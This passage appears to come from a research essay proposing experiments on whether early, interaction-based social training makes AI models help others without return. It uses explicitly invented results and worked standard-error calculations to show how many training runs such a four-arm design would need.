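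A durability test could start from saved copies of the finished system. The tester would train one copy on rewards for its own score alone, another among exploitative partners, and a third on transcripts in which cheating succeeds. A fourth copy would receive the same amount of neutral training, because any further training can change a model. All four would then repeat the test of helping without return. Suppose the original system helps in 80% of cases, a comparable system without social training helps in 20%, and the copy trained among exploiters helps in 50%. It has kept

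(50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5

or half of what the social training added. The tester should also check whether the copy recovers in better company, as an agent may become guarded among exploiters without losing its concern for everyone else.

### Separating early from late, and interaction from text

A system could pass every test without showing that Pezzulo and colleagues are right about why. Their argument combines two ideas, that social learning should start at the outset and that it should happen through interaction. An experiment can separate them by training four groups of models, or arms. Here are some invented results, showing how often each arm helps when the other can't repay, punish or observe it:

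| When social training happens | Through interaction | From text |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 60% | 45% |
| Added later | 40% | 40% |

All the models would read the same ordinary text and receive the same amount of social material. Models in the interaction arms would play games with partners. In each text run, the model would read the transcripts from one interaction run, so it would see the same events without choosing any of the moves. All runs would have the same number of learning steps, and the computing used to produce each transcript would count towards both the interaction run and its matching text run. Every model would then go through the same final stage of ordinary training, because otherwise the late arms would have the advantage of more recent social training.

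If players in the interaction arms earned points for their partners' gains, the reward itself could produce a positive w. Each player should therefore be rewarded only for its own score, and the transcripts should show those scores.

The effect of timing is harder to isolate. An untrained network can't hold a conversation, so all four arms would need games that a beginner can play. Beginners also play badly, so the early transcripts would be poorer than the late ones. A few extra text runs that use the late transcripts early in training could show how much this difference matters.

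The result will also vary by chance, because two runs of the same method can produce different models. Suppose that helping rates within an arm have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that each arm has 10 runs. The standard error of the difference between two arms, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

15 × √(2/10) ≈ 6.7 points

The 20-point gap between early and late interaction in the table is about three times this. If timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

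The central claim needs a more demanding comparison, because early training might help whatever its source. In the table, starting early adds 20 points with interaction and 5 with text, so early interaction has a special benefit of 15 points. This figure depends on all four arms, so its standard error is larger:

15 × √(4/10) ≈ 9.5 points

A benefit of 15 points is then 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck. The researchers would need 20 runs in each arm, or 80 in total, to reduce the standard error to 6.7 points.

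Playing more games with each model doesn't solve this problem, because the extra games only measure that one model's behavior more precisely. If the researchers played 1,000 games with each of 10 models per arm and treated the 10,000 games as independent, they would calculate a standard error of about 0.7 points. A difference of 2 points would then look convincing, even though two runs of the same method usually differ by far more. The unit of analysis has to be the training run, because the claim is about what a training method produces.

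Chen follows the same principle by treating each society of agents, rather than each agent, as one observation, because its members share a history. The principle also applies to Vaid's experiments, in which more than 16,000 of the 20,111 agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Those agents provide strong evidence about that model, but evidence about models in general comes from the eight models Vaid tested.

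Existing experiments cover parts of the four-arm design. Minder and colleagues compared early with late text, but the text consisted of comments on values instead of records of interaction. Kumar and colleagues varied what the text said about people, but only after normal training. Weis and colleagues trained agents through interaction, but did not compare early with late training or interaction with text. None of these experiments crosses timing (early or late) with source (interaction or text), so they can't show whether early interaction has any effect that early text would not.
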